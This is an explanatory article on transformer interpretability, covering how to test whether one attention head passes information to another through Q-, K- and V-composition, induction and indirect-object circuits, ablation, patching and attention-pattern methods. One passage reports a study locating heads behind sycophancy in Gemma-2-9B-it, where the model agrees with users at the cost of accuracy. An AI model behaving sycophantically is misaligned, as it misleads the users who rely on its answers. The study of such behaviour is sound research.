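# How to tell whether one attention head passes information to another in a transformer

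## What it means for one attention head to pass information to another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer. It then uses the last token's vector to predict the next token. Each layer usually contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

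Circuit analysis tries to explain a transformer's behaviour by identifying the components responsible for it and the links between them. A typical claim is that head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9, counting from zero) passes information to head 9.9. The model has no dedicated connection between those two heads, so it isn't obvious what would make the claim true. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplied most of the concepts needed to explain this, through an analysis of small transformers with attention heads and no MLPs.

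### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token (in GPT-2, plus a vector that encodes the position). Each head and each MLP then reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. No component overwrites anything, so at any depth the stream at position i is a plain sum:

xᵢ = embeddingᵢ + outputs of all earlier heads at i + outputs of all earlier MLPs at i

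Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing and all layers communicate through it. A head in layer 2 can pass information directly to a head in layer 9, because the first head's output stays in the stream unless a later component adds the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and MLP neurons do this. Each head's output is added to those of all the other components, and any later component can read it. The stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and each head works with only 64, so different pairs of heads can keep their messages separate by using different directions.

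One complication is layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the stream before each component reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the rescaling into the neighbouring weights. The rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the same output from a sender reaches the receiver smaller when other components have written a lot to the stream.

### What a single head computes

Let i be the position at which a head writes and j any position it can see, which in GPT-2 means i itself and everything before it. Three learned matrices turn stream vectors into shorter ones:

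query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, key kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ. (Implementations also divide by the square root of the head's dimension, which the formulas here leave out.) A softmax then turns the row of scores for position i into weights, the attention pattern:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights exactly as they were, because only the differences between scores matter. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the average back to the size of the stream:

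outᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

To "attend to" a position means no more than to give it a large weight in this average.

Substitution reduces the four matrices to two. The score becomes sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the output becomes outᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, with W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes from the attended position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. When the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so the nonlinearity comes only from computing the pattern with the QK matrix. In GPT-2 small both matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank 64 at most, so a head responds to only a small part of the stream.

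### Q-, K- and V-composition

Suppose a sender has written a vector a into the stream, and call everything else in the stream u, so that x = u + a. Put this into the receiver's score and it falls into four terms:

sᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ + aᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ + uᵢᵀ W_QK aⱼ + aᵢᵀ W_QK aⱼ

The first term does not involve the sender. The second is Q-composition, in which the sender's vector at position i, where the receiver attends from, changes the query. The third is K-composition, in which the sender's vector at position j changes the key. In the last term, the sender changes both the query and the key. V-composition appears in the receiver's output, not in the score. It is the term Aᵢⱼ W_OV aⱼ, through which the receiver carries the sender's vector from j to i.

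The names come from Elhage and colleagues, who also point out that V-composition is quite different from the other two. Two heads linked through values move information twice in a row, so they act like one "virtual attention head", whose pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Q- and K-composition have no such simple equivalent. They change where the receiver attends, and can do so without any part of the sender's vector appearing in the receiver's output, so searching that output for what the sender wrote can miss them.

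### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the best-known link of this sort in a two-layer model. For simplicity, suppose each word is one token, and a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and then, some lines later, "Mrs" again. A model with this circuit uses three steps to raise the probability of "Dursley".

1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "Mrs" into the stream there.
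2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query from "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came just before, so query and key match and the score is high.
3. The induction head attends to "Dursley", and its OV matrix copies that token into the prediction.

The link is K-composition. A single head cannot do the job alone, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, because it computes its score from the two stream vectors at i and j, and without an earlier head the vector at "Dursley" holds no information about the word before it. They tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key in a learned proportion. In these "smeared key" models, one-layer models, which normally gain little from a longer context,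 gained much more, and deeper models acquired the ability earlier in training. This is good evidence about what the previous-token head contributes, at least in models of this size, but Olsson and colleagues warn against strong conclusions about large models.

The same paper defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's probability. A head can meet this definition no matter what supplies its keys. A later correction showed that, even in the original two-layer model, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

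Versions of this circuit also appear in other models. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found one in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. These models have a previous-token head and a next-token head in the first layer, and removing either causes the largest drop in the induction score. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied Gemma-2 9B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, using prompts whose worked additions are all one too high. The model normally adds the extra one too, but when its previous-token heads are removed, it reverts almost completely to its default behaviour.

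### The circuit for indirect object identification

The second test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such prompts. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. It averages 3.56.

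Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the prediction and found 26 heads in seven classes. At the last token, name-mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it. They avoid attending to "John" because S-inhibition heads (S for subject) have altered their queries. The S-inhibition heads, also at the last token, attend to the second "John" and read what earlier heads wrote there. Those earlier heads are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word after the first.

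| Sender | Receiver | Route | Where the sender writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | Keys | The word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Values | The second "John" |
| Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Values | The second "John" |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name-mover heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Queries | The last token |

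The first row is an induction circuit inside the larger one. The S-inhibition heads mainly get a position from the induction heads, roughly where the first "John" stands. This is an unusual use of induction heads, which by definition should promote the word that followed the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this position. For lack of time, they also skipped the check on the weights that would confirm the key link between previous-token and induction heads.

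Because the circuit contains every kind of composition, researchers use it to test methods. For example, in *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) treated one link of each kind as known and then looked for evidence of it in the weights. The links ran from previous-token heads to induction heads (key composition), from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads (value composition), and from S-inhibition heads to name-mover heads (query composition).

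### Ablation and activation patching

Claims about these circuits rest largely on two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output and observes what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over some set of prompts, or its output on another prompt. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues also found that it gave noisy results. If the replacement is an average, the information it removes depends on the prompts used. Some name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain that information. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

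An experimenter can also ablate a single route between two heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on a symbolic version of the IOI task, then subtracted the first layer's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query input, 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input. These drops add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. Accuracy near zero is also worse than guessing between the two names, so the subtraction presumably pushed the model towards the wrong name as well as deleting information.

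In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt but replaces an internal value with the one recorded on another prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with those from sentences in which the two names in the first clause had swapped places. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favored the wrong name. When they used outputs from sentences with different names in the same places, it fell only to 2.45. An ablation would have shown that the S-inhibition heads matter, but these two patches also show that the heads pass on information about position more than about the name itself.

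A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because ablating a component can leave the output almost unchanged even if that component was responsible for it in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This compensation is called self-repair.

### Three claims in one sentence

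"Head A informs head B" can mean three things of increasring strength. The weakest is a permitted channel, where B's matrices will respond to a certain vector if A writes it. This depends on the model's weights and not on any particular input. The second is transmission, where A's output changes what B computes on some given inputs. The strongest is behavioural use, where the information that passes from A to B changes the model's output on the task under study.

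Whether a channel exists is a matter of degree. For K-composition, the channel depends on the product of receiver B's QK matrix and sender A's OV matrix. This product is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every pair of heads in different layers has some channel. Composition scores measure its strength. Transmission requires a comparison. A's output changes what B computes relative to some other output that A might have given, and the answer may depend on which alternative is chosen. Behavioural use also depends on the measure, since a link can slightly shift a probability without changing the model's top prediction.

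When a text does not repeat itself, the induction circuit has a channel but no transmission. Elhage and colleagues report that if the current token has not occurred before, induction heads attend to the first token of the text and "do nothing". The weights are unchanged, and the previous-token head still writes at every position. But no key matches the query well enough to draw attention away from the first token, where the value vector tends to be small. The previous-token head's output presumably still contributes to the induction head's raw attention scores, but it makes almost no difference to what the induction head writes.

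Suppose a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. The previous-token head enables the induction head to attend to "Obama" and copy it. But "Obama" would probably be the model's first choice anyway, because it follows "Barack" so often that the embeddings alone can encode the association. If so, information passes between the heads but has no behavioural use, as measured by the model's first choice. Olsson and colleagues note that some tokens seem to be predictable by both routes.

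The second route may also run through more heads of the same kind. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) took the five heads in each of several models that attend most strongly in the induction pattern, and ablated them on repeated random text, where ordinary word associations don't help. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repetition, depending on the model. In the model with the smallest loss, the five heads were nearly dispensable even though they attended to the right places. Something must have supplied their keys, so transmission to them is likely, though the ablation did not test it. That model may still depend on induction, but it does not depend much on the links to these five heads.

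The evidence for behavioural use is a loss in performance that appears when the heads in question are removed but not when other heads are. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear case on the receiver's side. When all induction heads were set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences at chance level, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. On the sender's side, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B and nine in OLMo 1B. Accuracy on synthetic induction fell to zero in both models, but from very low starting points of 4.05% and 1.00%. In OLMo, ablating random heads as a control raised accuracy by 1.2 points, a larger change than the real ablation produced, so only the Pythia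 result carries much weight.

Ablating a previous-token head removes its output from every later component at once, including all the induction heads and the MLPs. A drop in performance therefore shows that the task depends on the sender, but not which later components use its output. To attribute the drop to one pair of heads, the experimenter has to change the sender's output only in the receiver's input and leave the rest of the model with the original, as path patching does.

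## Evidence from attention patterns

One run of a model gives every head's attention pattern, whereas path patching needs separate runs for each route. Patterns are also easy to plot and read, so researchers usually start with them when looking for links between heads. They use patterns to sort heads into types such as "previous-token" and "induction". They also infer a link when a receiver attends to the position where a sender wrote, concluding that the receiver has read what the sender wrote.

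### Scoring heads by where they attend

A pattern score measures how much more attention a head gives to one kind of position, the target, than to the rest. For a previous-token head, the target is the position just before the current token. For an induction head, it is the position after the current token's previous occurrence. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) divides a head's average attention to the target by its average attention to other positions. A head counts as a previous-token head if that type fits it best and the ratio is at least 100. The threshold for induction heads is 50.

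Xu uses two further scores for IOI prompts, both taken at the last token. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they are:

name-mover score = attention to "Mary" / attention to whichever "John" gets more

S-inhibition score = attention to whichever "John" gets more / attention to "Mary"

To qualify as an S-inhibition candidate, a head must score at least 2 and give one of the "John"s a weight of at least 0.1.

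An induction score depends on the text used to compute it and on how strictly it defines a match. Olsson and colleagues scored heads on repeated random tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting attention heads, uses ordinary text. Both versions count only exact repeats of a token, but some heads match more loosely. In Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which ends an earlier line and has the same vowel. The head then promotes a line break as the next token, just as an ordinary induction head copies the token it attends to. Neither score counts such matches, so a low score does not rule out induction in this broader sense.

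### What a pattern leaves out

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads attend from the last token to the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads have written. The S-inhibition heads do read the duplicate-token heads' output, but the attention pattern alone doesn't establish this. A receiver at position i takes Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ from position j, where xⱼ is the sum of everything that earlier components have written at j. By the time S-inhibition head 8.6 reads the stream, 96 heads and 8 MLPs have added to that sum, and the attention weight Aᵢⱼ multiplies all their contributions equally. The OV matrix determines which of those contributions affect the receiver's output. If it maps the sender's vector to zero, the receiver gets nothing from the sender, even with an attention weight of 0.9 on that position.

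A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose vector has length 0.1 after multiplication by the OV matrix, and a weight of 0.05 to a position whose vector has length 10. The contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with less attention contributes more to the output. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post, makes the same point with a toy model that looks up the bit at a given memory address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was clearly reading the right cell. But when the memory was large, the final query's attention barely concentrated on that cell for most addresses. Activation patching showed that the bit moved towards the output position over several layers.

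The pattern also doesn't explain why a head attends where it does, which is the main question in K-composition. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku 3.5 that attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. They split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The text is about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes Zambian features at "a", where the later head reads them. The later head's pattern shows which position it attends to, but doesn't show what information is there or which component wrote it.

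Links through queries are even easier to miss, because the sender writes at the position the receiver attends *from*. A search for the name-mover heads' senders only at "Mary", where those heads attend, would miss the S-inhibition heads, which write at the last token.

Low attention can also be misleading, since a sending head may work by reducing the receiving head's attention to a token. The head that attends from "Ivory" to "a" seems to respond to mismatches. Luger and colleagues gave the model 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country token to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. If an earlier head marked a city as French, a head like this would attend less to that city from "France". The information passed between the two heads would then appear in the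 attention pattern only as a small weight.

### Patterns compared with interventions

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention explains what a model does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the dispute to 2019, when attention plots were already often used as explanations. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that a token's attention correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of its importance, and that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to what the model uses, so attention could be informative without being proof. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined how to test faithfulness, and other researchers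 ablated heads. Michel and colleagues (2019) found that most of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, contributed little to performance. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention patterns are useful for generating hypotheses but that only interventions can confirm them.

Several studies from 2026 again test whether the heads or positions that stand out in attention patterns are also the ones that matter to the model's output. None of them isolates a link between two particular heads, so they are only indirect evidence about whether one head passes information to another.

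A head can attend selectively without being important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows this in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. The paper measures how narrowly each head attends, using an entropy score that is low when attention is concentrated on a few positions. On a dataset whose target was a·b + c, heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both scored 0.22. Ablating head 2 had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times that of any head outside that layer, while ablating head 0 had almost no effect. A second synthetic dataset gave a similar contrast. However, entropy doesn't measure where attention goes, so the two heads may have been attending to different columns, and the result doesn't show that heads with identical patterns can differ in importance.

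Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared attention patterns with ablations in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral persona and with three sycophantic ones. Head 26.12 (L26H12 in their notation) shifted its attention the most under all three sycophantic personas, but they report that removing the head barely changed the output. They conclude that the shift results from information already in the residual stream and does not cause the behaviour.

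They also found the reverse case in head 30.7, which none of their six measures of attention patterns and output size flagged, but ablation did. Setting the head to zero disrupted the warm, harmony-seeking persona 2.34 times as much as it disrupted the other two on average. Head 30.7 is a good reason not to screen by patterns alone, but head 26.12 is a weaker example than it first appears. Removing even the ten highest-priority heads together had less than 5% of the effect of removing a whole layer in this model, so it would have been surprising if one head had mattered much. Self-repair could also hide a real contribution from head 26.12.

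Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, looked at input positions instead of heads. Konda trained 50 small transformers to sort elliptic curves, which are objects from number theory, into two classes using 128 numbers per curve. The attention patterns were broadly right about which positions mattered. Of the 200 first-layer heads, 198 attended more to prime-numbered positions than to the others, which makes sense because the numbers at the prime positions determine all the rest.

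Attention weights were a poor guide to which primes mattered. Konda patched one position at a time with its vector from a curve of the other class, averaging over 200 pairs of curves. Position 31 had the largest effect, moving the output 3.4% of the way towards the other class, but its attention weight was below 0.01. Position 11 had a weight of 0.101 and an effect below 1%. Position 13 ranked high on both, with a weight of 0.095 and an effect of 3.1%. However, these weights come from one of the four first-layer heads, while a patch changes what all four read, so another head might have attended to position 31. The mismatch shows that one head's pattern is a bad summary of the model, but not that information flows through positions that no head attends to.

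An experimenter can also change the pattern itself. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, did this with four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. Earlier work had picked out these heads because their largest attention weight fell on the subject more often than a simple rule based on position would predict. The test sentences looked like "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the subject and "made" fits the distractor, "bed". At the verb, Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the distractor. They measured the result as

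subject preference = (p − p_bed) / (p_flower − p_bed)

Here p is the probability of "blooming" when the only choices are "blooming" and "made". The reference values p_flower and p_bed come from sentences with only one noun, "The flower is" and "The bed is". A preference of 1 means the model treats "flower" as the subject, and 0 means it treats "bed" as the subject.

If these heads determined what the model took as the subject, the preference should have dropped from 0.94 to below 0.5, but it dropped only to 0.72. Timkey and Linzen then compared the four heads with random sets of four other heads, resampling heads and sentences 100,000 times. The random heads had the larger effect in 12.32% of the samples, so the effect of the subject-verb heads was not reliably larger on this measure. On a second measure, based on the whole distribution over next words, the random heads had the larger effect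 in 3.46% of the samples, just under the 5% threshold. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it covers only 48 sentences and one type of construction.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may be available elsewhere in the network. One possible place is the distractor, "bed". It comes after "flower", and the four heads are in layers 2 to 6, so heads in earlier layers could already have written information about "flower" at "bed". A head forced to attend to "bed" could therefore still receive information about "flower".

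In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) come closer to testing a route. Their model, Laya, picks among options, each with a name and a description, using a score read at a marker token in front of each option. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 cases. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (of 28, counting from zero) cut this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Information about the name therefore travels by this route and affects the model's choice.

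Attention weights were of mixed help in finding the route. Khan and colleagues computed the rank correlation between attention to the names and the effect of intervening, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.73 for 13 windows of four layers each, which overlap and so are not independent, and 0.01 for the 448 individual heads. But the interventions differed. For the windows, Khan and colleagues blocked only the attention from markers to names, while for the heads they replaced each head's entire output with its average, which also removes everything else the head does. The computation was also spread over many heads, and no single ablation reduced the error by more than 8.8 percentage points. The near-zero correlation is therefore strong evidence against ranking heads by attention and expecting the top one to be essential, but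 weaker evidence that heads with high attention to names fail to read them.

### Patterns as a source of hypotheses

Attention patterns are still a quick way to decide what to test. In the "chikumbuso" case, Luger and colleagues found the sender by ranking all heads on how strongly they attend from "a" to "chikumbuso", then checking what the top-ranked head writes. This meant they didn't have to analyse the output of every earlier head.

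Luger and colleagues also used attention patterns to discover three separate behaviours in a single early head. One involves years, which the model splits into two tokens. In "1776", for example, the head attends from "776" back to "1". The patterns suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they ran a quick check by varying the year in a fixed sentence, they found strong attention only up to 1986.

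Xu applied the approach more systematically, using pattern scores to choose candidate heads and then ablating them. The study covered four tasks and three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. As a control, Xu ablated random heads from the same layers. The table shows the changes in accuracy on the IOI task, in percentage points.

| Heads ablated, chosen by pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
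|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In each model, at least one type of attention pattern identified heads that mattered, but the type varied between models. The strength of a pattern didn't predict whether its heads mattered. Head 13.1 in Pythia 1B has the sharpest name-mover pattern, giving the right name about 20 times as much attention as the wrong one. The best scores in the other two models were 4.25 and 7.66. Yet Pythia was the only model in which ablating the top five name-mover candidates did no damage.

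The name-mover candidates in Pythia may have a causal role that other heads can take over. When Xu ablated them along with the S-inhibition candidates, accuracy fell to 37.6%, about 20 points lower than after ablating the S-inhibition candidates alone. Xu may therefore be too quick to call the name-mover candidates "correlates", meaning heads with the expected pattern but no causal role.

Selecting heads by their attention patterns can pick out heads that make performance worse. In another of Xu's tasks, the model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. Pythia 1B got 49.0% right, and 86.4% after Xu removed the five heads whose patterns best fitted the task. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink, and only secondarily to the right city.

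The exact figures warrant caution because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3% for the same model. The prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way. The broader finding, that heads with the expected pattern range from essential to harmful, does not depend on the IOI task alone.

### When a change in the pattern is the right measurement

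A pattern becomes much stronger evidence when the experimenter changes the sender's output and nothing else. Suppose the sender wrote a at position j, and the experimenter replaces it with a′ only where the receiver computes its keys. Leaving aside the rescaling by layer normalisation, the receiver's attention score changes by

Δsᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)

If the attention pattern changes as a result, this is transmission by K-composition, because nothing else was different. For Q-composition, the experimenter replaces the sender's vector at position i, in the receiver's query, and the scores for all the positions it can see may change at once:

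Δsᵢⱼ = (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)ᵀ W_QK xⱼ

In both cases the pattern is a natural thing to measure, because queries and keys serve only to determine it. But a change in the pattern doesn't guarantee a change in the model's answer.

A test of whether one head passes information to another should change only the sender. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the text about the trip, and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10, and with 51 other African countries the median was 0.27. This supports the idea that the later head attends less when the two places match. But the replacement changed the receiver's own query and left the text around "chikumbuso" unchanged, so it did not test whether the earlier head supplied the Zambian feature at "a". To test that, an experimenter would keep the text the same and replace the earlier head's output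 at "a" with its output from a text unrelated to Zambia, only in the later head's keys. If the earlier head does supply the feature, attention from "Ivory" to "a" should fall.

To detect V-composition, the experimenter has to measure what the receiver writes, because changing the sender's vector only in the receiver's values cannot change the receiver's attention pattern. For example, suppose an S-inhibition head gives the second "John" a weight of 0.8, and its OV matrix turns a duplicate-token head's message into +1 along some direction. The message contributes +0.8 to the output. If the experimenter reverses the message only in the values, it contributes −0.8, but the weight on "John" is still 0.8, so someone who looked only at the pattern would wrongly conclude that nothing had passed between the heads.

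## Evidence from the size of a head's output

Because a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, researchers also measure the size of a head's output. The simplest measure is the norm, or length, of the output vector, ‖outᵢ‖. For example, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this norm as a head's "contribution" to processing a token. The norm takes only one run of the model to compute and reflects both the attention weights and the values. But it gives one number for the whole head, so it doesn't show which position the output came from, let alone which head sent the information.

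### Attention weights multiplied by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, split the output by position. A head's output is the sum of Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ over the positions it can see, so the contribution of position j has the length

‖Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ‖ = Aᵢⱼ ‖W_OV xⱼ‖

Anyone who compares positions by their attention weights alone is assuming that the second factor is the same everywhere.

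In BERT, the lengths of the vectors that a head's attention weights multiply are not constant. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the model on 992 sequences from Wikipedia and found that these lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Some of this variation offsets large attention weights. Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator token at the end of each paragraph, but that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large, so it contributed little to the heads' outputs. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rare words also tended to have longer vectors than common ones (a rank correlation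 of 0.75), while attention weights hardly depended on rarity (0.06).

To study a link between two heads, the experimenter has to replace xⱼ, which contains the output of every earlier component, with the sender's vector aⱼ. The result, Aᵢⱼ ‖W_OV aⱼ‖, is the length of what the receiver copies from that sender, so it is a reasonable measure of V-composition. It doesn't detect Q- or K-composition, in which the sender changes Aᵢⱼ itself. Lengths also don't add the way vectors do. If two positions contribute (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each contribution has length 5, but their sum is zero.

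### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, allow for such cancellation by comparing each contribution with the total. Suppose a vector y in the residual stream is the sum of z₁, z₂ and so on. Each part gets the score

proximity(zₖ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zₖ − y‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the part's share, or "importance". For example, (10, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, 0) add up to (6, 1). Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, so their shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. The vector (−4, 0) is four times as long as (0, 1) but gets no share, because it points against the total.

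The method starts from the final vector at the last token and keeps every contribution whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 3%. It then does the same for the vectors those contributions came from, and so on down the model. This produces a graph of the main routes to one prediction. For 50 IOI prompts, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

The routes were largely made up of heads from the IOI circuit, but on nearly every prompt they also included several other heads. These extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, so they contribute a lot to the stream whether or not a name is repeated. They see including these heads as a strength, because the method finds components that matter in general as well as those specific to a task. But size alone didn't separate the two groups,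 so they had to compare prompts.

The routes are also weak evidence for particular links between heads. The method treats attention weights as constants, so it traces only what heads carry through their values. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) raises this objection and adds that the scores have no sign, so a head that suppresses something looks the same as one that promotes it. The S-inhibition heads affect the name-mover heads through queries, which the method doesn't trace. They can still appear in the routes because they write at the last token, where their output stays in the residual stream until the prediction. Their presence then reflects how much they write there and isn't evidence that they affect the name-mover heads.

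In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the routes against interventions. They adapted the method to rank links between components, then kept between 0.1% and 100% of the links and ablated the rest by substituting values from another prompt. The score is the average distance between the behaviour of the reduced model and that of the full model, so lower is better. The table compares the routes with random links and with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each link.

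| Model (IOI task) | Information flow routes | Edge attribution patching | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The routes did better than random links in 8 of the 11 combinations of model and task, but worse than random links on IOI in the two largest models. The test favours methods that compare prompts, because links that contribute equally to both prompts take up places in the limited number of links the routes can include without improving the score. The poor results therefore show that size is a bad guide to what makes the model treat two prompts differently, but the routes may still correctly describe what the stream contains. They did better in a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where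 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.71 at telling real links from others, close to the 0.73 of edge attribution patching.

The adapted formula also can't distinguish between receiving heads in the same layer. It compares the sender's output with the receiver's entire input, which is the same for every head in that layer. The sender therefore gets the same score for all of them, including heads that don't respond to its output.

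### Why size is not transmission

A small example separates size from effect. Suppose a receiver can attend to two positions, key 1 and key 2, and the stream at both is (0, 0, 1). The receiver's query, after multiplication by the QK matrix, is (0, 4, 0), so each attention score is four times the second coordinate of the vector at that key. Both scores start at 0 and each key gets a weight of 0.50. Leaving layer normalisation aside for the moment, three senders have the following effects, each on its own:

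| Sender | Writes | Length | Scores for keys 1 and 2 | Weight on key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0) at key 1 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) at key 1 | 1 | 4 and 0 | 0.98 |
| C | (0, 1.25, 0) at both keys | 1.25 | 5 and 5 | 0.50 |

Sender A's output is ten times as large as B's but has no effect on the receiver, because A writes to the first coordinate and the receiver doesn't read it. Real heads are also selective, since their QK matrices respond to only a small part of the residual stream.

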